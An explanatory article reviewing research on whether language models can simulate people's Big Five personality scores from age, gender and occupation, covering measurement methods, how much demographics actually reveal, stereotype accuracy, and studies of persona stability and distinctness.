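# Can language models simulate human personality from age, gender and occupation?

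## What does it mean to simulate a personality from a few facts?

Personality simulation means having a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fill in a personality questionnaire while playing the role of a particular person. The description of that person can range from a single line to the transcript of a two-hour interview. A sparse profile is a short description that contains only a few demographic facts, such as age, gender and occupation.

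To simulate the personality of a 45-year-old male accountant, a researcher describes him in one sentence, tells the model to answer as he would, and gives it statements from a questionnaire in the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. Two of the statements are "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot". The model rates each from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). If it rates the first 2 and the second 4, both answers describe a quiet man, so the scorer reverses the second rating, turning the 4 into a 2, and the accountant averages 2 out of 5 on extraversion. Another 48 statements complete his personality profile. However, many real men fit the same one-sentence description, and they don't all have the same personality.

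### Traits and their scores

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. Most research on simulated personality uses the Big Five, which describes personality by five traits that people have to varying degrees. UBC Sauder's *Ten Item Personality Inventory (TIPI)*, a page on a very short test, describes openness as being open to new experiences and complex, conscientiousness as being dependable and self-disciplined, extraversion as being extraverted and enthusiastic, and agreeableness as being sympathetic and warm. It lists the fifth trait as emotional stability (calm, emotionally stable), which is the opposite of neuroticism. Psychologists derived the five traits from vocabulary rather than theory. IPIP's *Finding Scales to Measure Particular Personality Constructs* recounts that they kept finding the same five factors in different sets of trait words, and that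 Lewis Goldberg coined the name "Big Five" in 1981.

Studies in this area also use two other schemes. HEXACO adds a sixth trait, honesty–humility, and shifts some of the boundaries between the other five. Hans Eysenck's scheme has three traits: extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism (roughly, tough-mindedness and disregard for convention). In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave language models the short form of Eysenck's questionnaire, which has 24 yes-or-no questions. Six of these form a "lie scale", used to detect people who present themselves too favourably.

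In all these questionnaires, people rate statements about themselves. Under the IPIP scoring rule, a statement that indicates the trait earns 1 to 5 points as agreement rises, a reverse-keyed statement, which indicates the opposite, earns 5 down to 1, and the scorer adds up the points. Many studies then divide by the number of statements to get back to a 1–5 scale. This matters when comparing errors between studies, because six points on a ten-item sum is 0.6 on the averaged scale. Reverse-keyed statements reduce the effect of a tendency to agree with everything. The extraversion scale in the 50-item questionnaire has five statements keyed each way, so somebody who answers "very accurate" to all ten gets 25 points from one half and 5 from the other, for an average of exactly 3.

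Personality questionnaires vary in length. The Big Five Inventory, a common choice, has 44 statements, including eight on extraversion and nine on conscientiousness, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) develops a 120-item questionnaire that also breaks the five traits into thirty narrower ones.

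The IPIP sample questionnaire asks people to describe themselves in relation to others they know "of the same sex as you are, and roughly your same age", which makes it awkward to simulate answers from demographics. Maples, Williamson and colleagues use the same wording in *The IPIP-NEO-60*, a shorter related questionnaire. A real 45-year-old accountant who follows this instruction compares himself with other men of about his age. A model that reasons "men of 45 tend to be reliable, so agree" describes the group instead of comparing him with it.

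### Persona prompts and what people want them for

The sentence about the accountant and the instruction to answer as him form a persona prompt. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) put a profile in the prompt and had DeepSeek's chat model answer Johnson's 120 statements. They sent the statements in batches of twenty because the model returned only about fifty answers when given all of them at once. One of their cut-down profiles describes a 33-year-old Black woman in the United States who works in the private sector in an "other-service" occupation. Another reads, in full, "You are a 23-year-old woman."

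Often a model expands the few facts into a fuller profile before answering a personality questionnaire as that person. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts personas by how much of them a model has written. The first kind is sampled from census data and gives age, sex, race and state. In the second, a model adds income, education and occupation. The third also includes politics and leisure tastes, and the last is a free-form life story. A model that answers as a character with such a life story is answering for someone it has largely made up, and the personality may have come from the story rather than the original facts.

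Simulating a personality from a few facts is attractive mostly because the facts are cheap to collect. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, paid each participant $60 for a two-hour interview and a first round of surveys and experiments, whereas censuses already record age, sex and occupation for whole populations. Social scientists and market researchers hope to use personas as "silicon samples" in place of human survey respondents. Others want to try out policies or social experiments on whole simulated populations. Product designers write personas to represent their users, and *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) describes a prompting method that lets them specify the exact age, gender and occupation they want. Fiction and entertainment need characters who behave consistently. Three of the researchers on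 the Park study also co-founded a company, Simile, that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth co-founded another, Prior Foundry, that simulates populations.

### Four different claims

"Language models can simulate personality" may mean any of these:

1. Distinctness: the model gives different profiles different personalities.
2. Group match: simulated groups resemble the real groups with the same profiles.
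3. Individual match: the simulation resembles the particular person whose facts went into the prompt.
4. Possession: the simulation has the traits, in whatever sense a person has them.

People slide between them easily, and evidence for one is regularly offered as if it supported the next.

Distinctness is the easiest standard to meet. A model that made every accountant shy and every nurse warm in every run would pass any test of it, whatever real accountants and nurses are like. Bai and colleagues found something similar. When they ran their shortened profiles repeatedly, the results fell mostly into separate clusters, one per character. But when they generated a population of 600 from census-style data, it scored well above the human figures on agreeableness and conscientiousness and well below them on neuroticism.

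To test for a group match, researchers need real answers sorted by demographics. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of such tests, includes 50 Big Five statements answered by 19,719 volunteers, whom it groups by country, gender and age bracket. A model could pass such a test perfectly without describing individuals accurately. Suppose we collected the real scores of a thousand 45-year-old male accountants, shuffled them, and gave each man one set at random. The average, the spread and the number of extraverts would all be right, but the scores assigned to any given man would be a random pick from the group.

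Predicting individuals well does not guarantee that a model will reproduce the distribution of a population's answers. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 models on each ability, using a mix of personality surveys, economic games and other tasks. Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, came second on populations and 18th on individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 came third on individuals and ninth on populations, a pattern that cautious guessing produces. Predicting something near the average for everyone keeps individual errors small but makes the simulated people far too alike.

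Accurately simulating someone's personality is not enough to show that a model has traits of its own. The wife of an introverted accountant could probably fill in his personality questionnaire with few mistakes, but doing so would not make her an introvert. Whether the model has traits needs a separate argument.

### Guessing traits, acting them out, and the default character

Much of the published success in simulating personality comes from an easier task than the accountant's, because the prompt already describes the personality. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) gives the model a person's own answers to 20 Big Five statements ("You are the life of the party: Disagree") and has it play that person on other psychological scales. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) uses 100 characters, built by crossing two genders, five world regions and ten personality types. Each type has one trait set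 very high or very low and the other four moderate, and the character's description expresses these levels as behaviour, such as drawing energy from conversation. If such a character scores high on extraversion, the model has followed the description, which is useful for fiction but doesn't show whether it could have guessed the extraversion from an age and a job.

A single profile can combine the two tasks. Li and colleagues' example persona, a 27-year-old data analyst, comes with a full set of demographic facts but also with his Big Five scores, including 3.8 for extraversion. His answers to a personality questionnaire would mostly repeat the scores he was given.

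Huang and colleagues separately test two ways of guessing personality from demographics. In the first, the model receives a person's demographics and estimates a trait score directly. In the second, it receives the same facts and one questionnaire statement, and predicts the person's response. Only the second task resembles a persona prompt. A model might correctly estimate that a group averages 3.4 on extraversion, yet predict responses to individual statements that average to a different score.

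Models also show a personality when the prompt describes nobody. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces a template of this sort, which introduces each statement as a characteristic that "may or may not apply to you" and describes no persona. Bai and colleagues ran their questionnaire 300 times without a persona and found a fairly steady default personality, low in neuroticism. Park and colleagues ran an "empty persona", the same prompt with no information about the person, 200 times. All 200 runs gave the same answer on 83% of the items.

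This default could also explain almost any result from a sparse profile. If the simulated accountant comes out calm and agreeable, the model may have inferred those traits from his occupation, or the profile may have given it so little information that it answered much as it would have for anyone. Comparing his results with those from the empty prompt shows what the three facts changed.

### Measuring the match

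Studies measure how well simulated scores match real ones using two kinds of correlation and one kind of error. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two sets of numbers rise and fall together in exact proportion; at 0, they have no linear relation; and at −1, one falls as the other rises. The example below uses three invented people and a simulation that assumes people grow less outgoing with age.

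| Person | Scores | Open. | Consc. | Extrav. | Agree. | Neurot. | Within-person correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 28, nurse | real | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | | |
| | simulated | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Ben, 45, accountant | real | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | | |
| | simulated | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| Carla, 61, teacher | real | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | | |
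| | simulated | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.5 |

The within-person correlation is calculated along the rows, comparing each person's five simulated scores with their five real ones. It measures how well the simulation reproduces which of a person's traits are high and which are low. The average is 0.82, which looks excellent.

The across-person correlation compares real and simulated scores down a column, for one trait at a time. It measures how well the simulation reproduces who scores higher than whom. For extraversion, the real scores are 2, 3 and 4 and the simulated scores are 3.5, 3 and 2.5, so the order is reversed and the correlation is −1.

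Both figures are correct. The within-person correlation is high because all three people, like most people, are more agreeable and conscientious than neurotic, and a simulation can score well by reproducing this general pattern. Giving all three the same profile of 3, 4, 3, 4, 1 raises the average within-person correlation to 0.88. The across-person correlation is then undefined, because the simulated scores no longer vary between people.

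Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between simulated and real scores, in scale points. Ana's gaps are 0, 0, 1.5, 1 and 0, which average 0.5, and the average for all three people is 0.47. The identical profile has an error of 0.40, so on this measure too, ignoring the demographics would have given better results. Adding one point to every simulated score in the table would leave both correlations unchanged but raise the mean absolute error from 0.47 to 1.07.

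The same gaps between measures appear in real data. Park and colleagues use the within-person correlation for their main Big Five results. Simulations built from the two-hour interviews had a within-person correlation of 0.83, but their across-person correlation, averaged over the five traits, was 0.56. When the participants retook the questionnaire two weeks later, their scores had a within-person correlation of 0.95 and an across-person correlation of 0.86 with their earlier ones. The mean absolute error between their two sets of scores was 0.30 points, compared with 0.65 for predicting the sample average for everyone and 0.95 for random answers.

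The interview simulations had nearly the same within-person correlation as simulations built from survey answers (0.83 and 0.82), but a larger error (0.57 compared with 0.49). Splitting each person's error into parts explained the difference. The interview simulations reproduced the pattern of high and low traits about as well as the survey ones did, but they exaggerated the gap between a person's highs and lows and misjudged the overall level of the five scores by more.

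## How much do age, gender and occupation reveal about a real person?

A simulation based only on a person's age, gender and occupation can be only as accurate as those facts allow. If 45-year-old male accountants differ from one another almost as much as people in general do, no judge could predict one accountant's personality well from those three facts. Psychologists have measured how personality varies with each fact in large samples of real people, so it is possible to estimate this limit.

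Studies report these differences in standard deviations (SD) or as the share of variance explained. The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average. Variance is the SD squared, and the share explained by occupation is the part that comes from differences between the averages of occupations rather than differences among people in the same occupation. If occupation explained 100% of the variance in extraversion, all plumbers would be equally extraverted, and if it explained none, plumbers and actors would have the same average.

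### Age

Soto, John, Gosling and Potter (2011) compared 1,267,218 people aged 10 to 65 who took a personality test online. According to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, agreeableness and conscientiousness rose with age from young adulthood to late middle age, neuroticism fell, and extraversion showed no linear trend. Openness rose in these data, collected from 2003 to 2009, but fell in data the same online project collected from 1998 to 2000. Studies that recruit people by traditional means have consistently found that older adults score lower on both openness and extraversion. So someone who knows this research and learns that a man is 45 rather than 25 would still be unsure whether to raise or lower their estimates of his openness and extraversion.

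An average that stays flat with age can also hide opposite trends within a trait. *Within-Trait Heterogeneity in Age Group Differences in Personality Domains and Facets* describes a meta-analysis of 92 samples in which the sociable side of extraversion declined slightly with age, while the dominant side increased until middle age. The typical 45-year-old may therefore be more willing to take charge than at 25, but no more sociable.

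Most of these studies compare people of different ages at one time, which mixes the effects of growing older with those of belonging to a particular generation. This is a problem for theories of how personality develops, but not for guessing what today's 45-year-olds are like, because the age differences are useful for that whatever caused them.

Gender explains only about 1–6% of the variance in Big Five personality traits, according to earlier research summarised in *Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations* (Anni, Vainik and Mõttus, 2024). The paper suggests that age may explain only somewhat more.

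### Gender

The clearest gender differences are in neuroticism and agreeableness. *Gender Stereotypes of Personality* (Löckenhoff, Chan and colleagues, 2014) draws on self-reports from 22,642 adults and college-aged people in 26 countries. Women scored higher than men by 0.48 SD on neuroticism and 0.45 on agreeableness, but only 0.18 on extraversion, 0.11 on conscientiousness and 0.09 on openness.

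A difference of *d* SDs between two groups of equal size explains *d*² / (*d*² + 4) of the variance. By this formula, gender explains about 5% of the variance in neuroticism, 5% in agreeableness and less than 1% in each of the other three traits. If we picked a woman and a man at random, the woman would be more neurotic about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Men and women differ little in overall extraversion, partly because the differences in its components offset each other. Women scored 0.27 SD higher on warmth, while men scored 0.29 SD higher on excitement-seeking and 0.19 SD higher on assertiveness. Gender differences also vary in size between countries. *Linking gender differences with gender equality*, a literature review, reports a larger gap in agreeableness in more gender-equal countries, mainly because men there score lower.

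Researchers disagree about whether such differences are small when taken together. *The Distance Between Mars and Venus* puts the average Big Five difference in earlier studies at 0.16 to 0.19 SD, which means the male and female distributions overlap by about 87%. It argues that averaging badly understates the real difference, because small differences on several traits can add up to a large one. The proposed alternative is a single distance, *D*, that combines all the traits and accounts for the correlations between them. *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits* credits this measure to Del Giudice and colleagues. If the traits are uncorrelated, *D* is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For the five differences above, it is √(0.48² + 0.45² + 0.18² + 0.11² + 0.09²), or about 0.70, well above any of them alone.

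However, *D* measures how well someone could tell a person's gender from all five scores. Predicting the scores from gender is the opposite task, and combining traits doesn't make it easier. Gender still explains about 5% of the variation in neuroticism, and an average of just over 2% across the five traits. *D* can also be unstable, because squaring makes every chance difference count as positive. When *Watch-wearing as a marker of conscientiousness* compared two groups using *D*, it was 0.69 in the first sample and 0.23 in the second.

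### Occupation

People have more say over their occupation than over their age or gender, and employers select for personality too, so occupation might be expected to reveal more. Anni and colleagues expected it to explain about 10% of the variance. They collected job titles and answers to a 198-item questionnaire from 68,540 Estonian adults and compared 263 occupations, each with at least 25 members. After they removed the effects of age and gender, occupation explained 7% of openness, 4% of extraversion, 3% of neuroticism, and 2% each of agreeableness and conscientiousness. (With that many groups, chance alone would produce about 0.4%.)

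For 19,989 of the participants, someone who knew them well, usually a partner or spouse, also filled in the questionnaire about them. Occupation explained almost the same shares of these ratings as of the self-ratings, so the result doesn't depend on how people like to describe themselves.

Two earlier British studies, both using only three statements per trait, gave conflicting figures of 1–4% for 25 broad occupational groups and 7–10% for about 360 narrower ones. The second study may have raised its figures by not removing the effects of age and gender, and by using information about the jobs to adjust the personality scores. When Anni and colleagues also left in the effects of age and gender, their range rose only to 2–8%.

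A few occupations are highly informative. Actors averaged 0.8 SD above the population in neuroticism, and visual artists averaged 0.85 SD above it in openness. But most occupations are much closer to the average. In conscientiousness, all 263 occupations were within half an SD of the population average, and the tenth-highest was 0.27 SD above it.

Accounting is closer to the typical case. Accounting and bookkeeping clerks scored 0.41 SD below the population average in openness, among the ten lowest of any occupation. The clerks' SD was 0.89 times the population's, so if their scores follow a bell curve, about a third of them are more open than the average person. No accounting job was among the ten lowest-scoring occupations in extraversion, which included electronics engineers, software developers and laboratory technicians.

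Occupation reveals more about some narrow tendencies than about the broad traits. It explained 12% of the variance in answers to "Want to be in charge" and 9% for "Need a creative outlet", on which accounting clerks had the lowest average of any occupation.

### The most that three facts could reveal

Suppose that age, gender and occupation together explain a share *R*² of the variance in a trait. The best guess of a person's score is then the conditional mean, which is the average score of all real people with the same profile. Each person's real score is this mean plus a remainder. The remainders average zero within every profile, so the profile can't predict them. The correlation between the conditional means and the real scores is therefore the ratio of their SDs, √*R*². Any other guess made from the same facts is related to the real scores only through the conditional mean, so it can't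 have a higher correlation. The SD of the remainders is √(1 − *R*²) times the SD of the real scores.

If age, gender and occupation explain 5% of the variance in a trait (*R*² = 0.05), the best possible predictions from them would correlate at about 0.22 with people's actual scores, and the standard deviation among people with the same profile would still be about 97% of the whole population's. Someone who knew the exact average extraversion for each profile would then correctly pick the more extraverted of two people about 57% of the time.

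Adding the shares for the three facts gives a rough estimate of the real *R*². The occupational shares already exclude age and gender, so adding them doesn't count the same variance twice. The shares for age and gender can also be added because, as Löckenhoff and colleagues note, earlier research suggests that personality changes in much the same way for men and women across adulthood. The table below assumes a deliberately generous 7% for age, slightly above the top of the range for gender. Particular combinations, such as being young for a senior job, might add a little more.

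| Trait | Gender | Occupation | Age (assumed) | Total | Best across-person correlation | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 5% | 3% | 7% | 15% | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Agreeableness | 5% | 2% | 7% | 14% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Openness | under 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Extraversion | 1% | 4% | 7% | 12% | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Conscientiousness | under 1% | 2% | 7% | 9% | 0.30 | 0.95 |

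These limits are well below the accuracy of ratings by people who know the person. In the Estonian study, self-ratings correlated with ratings by partners and other informants at 0.45 for agreeableness, the lowest of the traits, and 0.59 for extraversion, the highest. Questionnaire imprecision explains little of the gap. Retest correlations in that study were 0.85 to 0.88, and correcting for this imprecision would raise a limit of 0.22 only to about 0.24.

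The possible gain in mean absolute error is even smaller. Park and colleagues got an error of 0.65 points by predicting the sample average for everyone. Perfect use of facts that explained 5% of the variance would reduce that error to about 0.63. Facts that explained 15% would reduce it to about 0.60, still twice the participants' own retest error.

All these figures assume that the judge always answers with the conditional mean, which gives everyone with the same profile the same score. Shuffling real accountants' scores among the accountants, as in the earlier example, would restore the spread but predict individuals much less accurately. The correlation across people would be *R*² (0.05) rather than √*R*² (0.22), and the error would be about 0.9 points, nearly as large as for random answers.

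### Are people's beliefs about these groups accurate?

To reach the limit, people would need to know exactly how groups differ, but they have only their stereotypes. Psychologists often use this word for any belief about a group, whether true or false. *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* distinguishes consensual stereotypes, which the members of a group share, from personal stereotypes, which one individual holds. Researchers usually measure consensual stereotypes by averaging many people's answers, and the averages tend to be more accurate than individual answers. SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a summary of more than 50 studies, reports that nearly all the accuracy correlations for consensual stereotypes exceed 0.50, but only about half of those for personal stereotypes do.

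*Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall of 57 studies covering many kinds of attributes. People correctly judged whether men or women were higher on an attribute in 85% of comparisons. Their estimates of the differences correlated with the real differences at 0.77 when averaged across participants, and at 0.54 for individuals.

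Löckenhoff and colleagues asked 3,323 people in 26 countries, mostly students, to rate the typical man or woman of their country at three ages on 30 narrow personality traits. The gender differences in these ratings correlated at 0.47 with those in real people's self-reports and at 0.67 with those in ratings of real people by someone who knew them. The gender differences in self-reports and in ratings by acquaintances correlated with each other at 0.78, so the raters of typical men and women came fairly close to the agreement one could reasonably expect.

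The raters still got some traits wrong. They believed women were more interested in ideas than men, but men scored higher in both self-reports and informants' ratings. They also overestimated how much more orderly women were than men, believing the difference was 0.41 SD when it was only 0.08 in self-reports. They underestimated the difference in neuroticism, which they believed was 0.26 SD but was 0.48 in self-reports.

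It is unclear whether people exaggerate gender differences in personality overall. Eagly and Hall concluded that they do. Löckenhoff and colleagues found no general exaggeration, with an average believed difference of 0.17 SD on the 30 traits, compared with 0.20 in self-reports and 0.17 in informants' ratings. But an SD of opinions about typical people is a different unit from an SD of real people's scores, which makes the sizes hard to compare but doesn't affect the correlations.

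The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for age. In a separate analysis of the same 3,323 raters, *Stereotypes of age differences in personality traits* (Chan, McCrae and colleagues, 2012) found that shared beliefs correlated strongly with real age differences but tended to exaggerate them. The raters saw adolescents as impulsive and undisciplined, and old people as less active and less open. Individual raters' stereotypes were considerably less accurate than the shared ones.

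Researchers have tested stereotypes about occupations less directly. In the University of Edinburgh's *Personality traits that typify job roles revealed in study*, René Mõttus calls many of these intuitions "quite accurate", but his team compared occupations with expectations from earlier research and did not survey the public's beliefs. Some results also differed from those expectations. For example, electronics engineers had the highest average agreeableness of the 263 occupations, although an earlier British study had placed electrical engineers among the lowest.

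Reasoning from what a job demands also worked poorly for some traits. Anni and colleagues compared average personality scores in 213 occupations with a US government database's ratings of how important various work styles are in each job. The importance of attention to detail correlated at only 0.08 with workers' average conscientiousness, which was not statistically significant. Inferring that accountants are conscientious because accounting needs care therefore has almost no predictive value when applied across occupations.

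Stereotypes can be accurate about groups without being accurate about individuals. A correlation of 0.67 across 30 traits means that people have a good idea of which traits differ most between the average man and the average woman, but not that they could guess a particular woman's scores nearly as accurately. Women are on average more neurotic than men, but someone who assumes that a particular woman is more neurotic than a particular man will be wrong more than a third of the time.

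The Estonian data show the same contrast. Across 176 occupations, average self-reported openness correlated at 0.90 with average informant-rated openness, whereas the correlation for individuals was 0.50. Averaging over dozens of plumbers cancels out most of what is peculiar to each of them, which a judge would need to know to describe one plumber.

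## Do models give stable and distinct personalities to sparse profiles?

Age, gender and occupation leave nearly all of a person's personality unspecified, but a model playing that person still has to respond to every statement in a personality questionnaire. Its answers might describe a different personality each time or the same one. To find out, researchers run the same profile many times and compare the results with those of other profiles. These tests check only stability and distinctness, so they don't need data from real people.

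### Three hundred questionnaires per profile

Bai and colleagues randomly chose five profiles that a model had written from census-style records, and made a cut-down version of each. DeepSeek V3 then answered the 120 statements 300 times for each of the ten profiles. In some runs it seemed to pick answers at random, so the researchers told it to justify every choice. That instruction may account for some of the stability they measured.

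In their first experiment, Bai and colleagues measured how far each result lay from the average for the same profile. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the scores and correlations between traits. They then calculated the coefficient of variation of these distances (their standard deviation divided by their mean). For all five characters, it was lower with the full profile (0.22 to 0.25) than with the cut-down one (0.28 to 0.34). They conclude that detail makes a simulated personality more stable.

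That doesn't follow from these figures. If every result moved halfway towards the average, the personality would clearly be more stable, but the mean distance and the standard deviation would both halve and their ratio would stay the same. The coefficient measures how uneven the distances are, not how large they are. (Applied to the trait scores themselves, it would measure stability.)

The second experiment is more informative. The researchers pooled the 300 results for one profile with the 300 for another, and had a clustering algorithm sort them into two groups without using the profile labels. They scored the sorting with the adjusted Rand index, which counts how often the algorithm is right about whether two results belong together, across all pairs, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. An index of 1 means the algorithm separated the two profiles' results perfectly, and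 0 means it did no better than chance.

When two groups are the same size and errors are equally common in both directions, the index is (1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the share of results placed in the wrong group. An index of 0.95 then means about 1% of results are misplaced, and an index of 0.08 means about 36% are. Random sorting would misplace 50%.

Bai and colleagues tested five of the ten possible pairs, and then all five profiles together.

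| Profiles compared | Index, cut-down | Index, full |
|---|---|---|
| Black man, 24, and Asian-Pacific man, 55 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Asian-Pacific man, 55, and Black woman, 33, service job | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Black woman, 33, service job, and woman, 23 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Woman, 23, and woman, 21, early in her career | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Woman, 21, early in her career, and Black man, 24 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| All five together | 0.73 | 0.98 |

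Four of the five pairs separated almost perfectly even when cut down. The two young women account for nearly all of the shortfall in the index for all five characters. The index would be 0.75 if the other three characters separated perfectly and the algorithm divided the two women's results at random.

Bai and colleagues explain the pattern with marginal utility, the economic term for the benefit of having one more unit of something. In their account, a few facts are enough to tell apart two characters with very different personalities, so more detail adds little. Two similar characters overlap until detail makes each one's results cluster more tightly, so more detail adds a lot. They point out that the distance between the two women's clusters grew only from 2.0 to 2.6 while the index rose from 0.08 to 0.92.

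This account rests mostly on one pair. The index can't exceed 1, so the other four pairs could improve by at most 0.05. The distance of 2.0 is also hard to interpret. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups will split even a single cloud of points into two, with some distance between their centres. With an index of 0.08, the groups it found barely corresponded to the two women, so the distance between those groups may be a poor measure of how different the women's personalities were.

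### What the profiles contained

The experiments with cut-down profiles test very short profiles, rather than age, gender and occupation in particular. The paper first describes the profiles as having "some of their content" removed, and later as reduced to "minimal attributes such as age, gender, and occupation". All five are printed in the appendix, and each is one sentence long. But only one names an occupation, the "other-service" job, and three give the person's race.

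The appendix also suggests a simpler explanation for the pair that failed to separate. One profile describes a 23-year-old woman with no other details, and the other a 21-year-old woman "navigating the early stages of your career and life". These descriptions fit almost the same people, so a good simulation should give them almost the same range of personalities. The index of 0.08 is therefore arguably the most realistic result in the table.

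In the full version, the differences between the two women came from text that a model had made up. Bai and colleagues note that the expansion step adds details of lifestyle, personality, clothing and hairstyle, and that the same starting facts produce quite different people on different attempts. *Agentic Society* (2024), an earlier paper with a nearly identical procedure, gives an example. From a record that includes an age of 39 and the job category "Prof-specialty", the model wrote a profile with a personality "marked by intelligence, diligence, and a compassionate understanding" of others. If a model given this profile then describes itself as diligent, it is repeating the profile rather than inferring diligence from the job.

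Bai and colleagues recognise part of this problem, which they call "double bias". The model's biases affect both the profile it writes and its answers to the questionnaire.

Whether the high separation scores of the other cut-down pairs are a success depends on what the 300 runs represent. If they represent one young man answering 300 times, they should agree closely, as a real person's answers do, and separate well from somebody else's. But if they represent 300 different men who fit the description, their results should overlap heavily with those for other groups. Real men and women differ by a combined distance of about 0.70 across the Big Five, as calculated earlier. With bell-shaped scores, even the best method of sorting them by personality would be right only about 64% of the time, which corresponds to an index of about 0.07. The simulated 21-year-old woman and 24-year-old man reached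 an index of 0.99.

DeepSeek seems to play much the same character each time it gets the same description, although millions of people fit that description. Bai and colleagues see the distinct characters as a sign that the model infers traits from a few clues. But the characters would be just as distinct if the model assigned an arbitrary, fixed one to each description.

The 33-year-old's results were especially consistent on conscientiousness. The model's explanation was that service work "often requires empathy, reliability, and a degree of resilience", especially for a Black woman, so the character may have come from the demands of the job. Reasoning from job demands worked poorly for conscientiousness in the Estonian data.

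With five profiles and one model, it is hard to know how far these results generalise. A study of newer models had different results on how much detail matters. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, play five patients from published case reports and fill in an eating-disorder questionnaire. They ran most versions 50 times. For five of the models, the standard deviation of a patient's scores averaged only 2–4% of the mean. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, the answer was identical in every run.

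The patient descriptions ranged from a full case history to little more than a diagnosis, age, gender, body mass index and how often the patient binged or purged. The level of detail explained about 1% of the variance in scores, compared with 14% for the patient being simulated and 49% for the choice of model. But even the shortest descriptions included a diagnosis, which is far more informative about eating-disorder symptoms than age is about extraversion.

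The stable answers were also wrong. The patient with the mildest symptoms scored 2.64 on a scale from 0 to 6, but the models playing her from the full case history averaged between 4.08 and 5.37. Running the models more times would have made these averages more precise without correcting the error.

### What models do with traits nobody mentioned

A sparse profile states no personality traits. *Is persona enough for personality?* (Ji, Tang and Kejriwal, 2024), an early study, tested what happens when just one trait is missing. The researchers generated 1,000 personas with a random age, gender, marital status, household income and number of children, but no occupation. They then added ten sentences describing each persona as high or low on five of the six HEXACO traits. GPT-3.5 answered a 60-statement HEXACO questionnaire as each persona.

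The model's scores matched the description, high or low, for 72% of the stated traits. The descriptions set each of these traits high or low at random, so a model that scored high on every trait would have matched about 50%. In 99% of the errors, the model scored high on a trait described as low. It also tended to score high on the trait that the description left out.

This tendency was strong for extraversion. Of 436 personas described as preferring quiet activities and being uncomfortable in large gatherings, only three scored low on extraversion. By contrast, 395 of the 413 personas described as low on emotionality (roughly, anxiety and need for support) scored low on that trait.

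Two features of the method affect these figures. Ji and colleagues counted any average above 2.5 as high, although the midpoint of a 1–5 scale is 3, so a persona who answered "neutral" throughout would count as high on every trait. The trait descriptions, which GPT-3.5 wrote, were also muddled. The pair of sentences for high agreeableness describes someone who often forgives others and also tends to hold grudges. When GPT-4 answered for 100 of the personas, 32 of the 51 with this description scored low on agreeableness, which is a reasonable interpretation of the description.

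Ji and colleagues also tested which demographic facts shifted which traits in GPT-3.5's answers. The clearest effects were those of income on emotionality and number of children on honesty–humility. Gender affected emotionality and conscientiousness, marital status affected agreeableness, and there was weaker evidence that age affected emotionality and that number of children affected agreeableness. The study reports only *p*-values, which measure how surprising the differences would be if the demographic fact had no influence. They don't measure how large a difference was or show whether richer personas were more or less emotional.

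No demographic fact had a significant effect on openness or extraversion. The extraversion result means little because even the sentences describing extraversion had no significant effect on it. Nearly every profile scored high on extraversion, which left almost no variation to explain.

Stable answers may also come from a model's default personality rather than from the profile. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured the personalities of several AI systems five times each under neutral conditions. The scores barely changed between repetitions, and neuroticism was low to moderate in every system. This matches the steady default that Bai and colleagues found in DeepSeek.

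### Changing the wording

If a model has inferred a personality from someone's age, gender and job, that personality should stay much the same when the same facts are presented differently. Repeating an identical prompt can't test this.

Rewording seems to matter little when a description states an extreme trait outright. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models descriptions of people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. They wrote each description in three equivalent ways and ran each version 50 times. The persona explained 92% of the variance in scores on a symptom questionnaire, and the wording explained 0.5%.

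The 92% depends on how far apart the personas were, with averages of 1 for the low group and 29 for the high group. Wording mattered much more within the moderate group. The average was 21.1 when the prompt described symptoms in words such as "often", but 15.1 when it rated them on a seven-point scale, a difference of a sixth of the whole range. An effect of this size could easily obscure the differences between accountants and nurses, which are much smaller than those between people with very mild and very severe symptoms.

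The order of the questions can also affect a model's personality profile. In *CAPE* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, like people, gave stable Big Five profiles whether the questions came in random order, grouped by trait or in rotation. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B gave unstable profiles, especially when the questions were grouped by trait.

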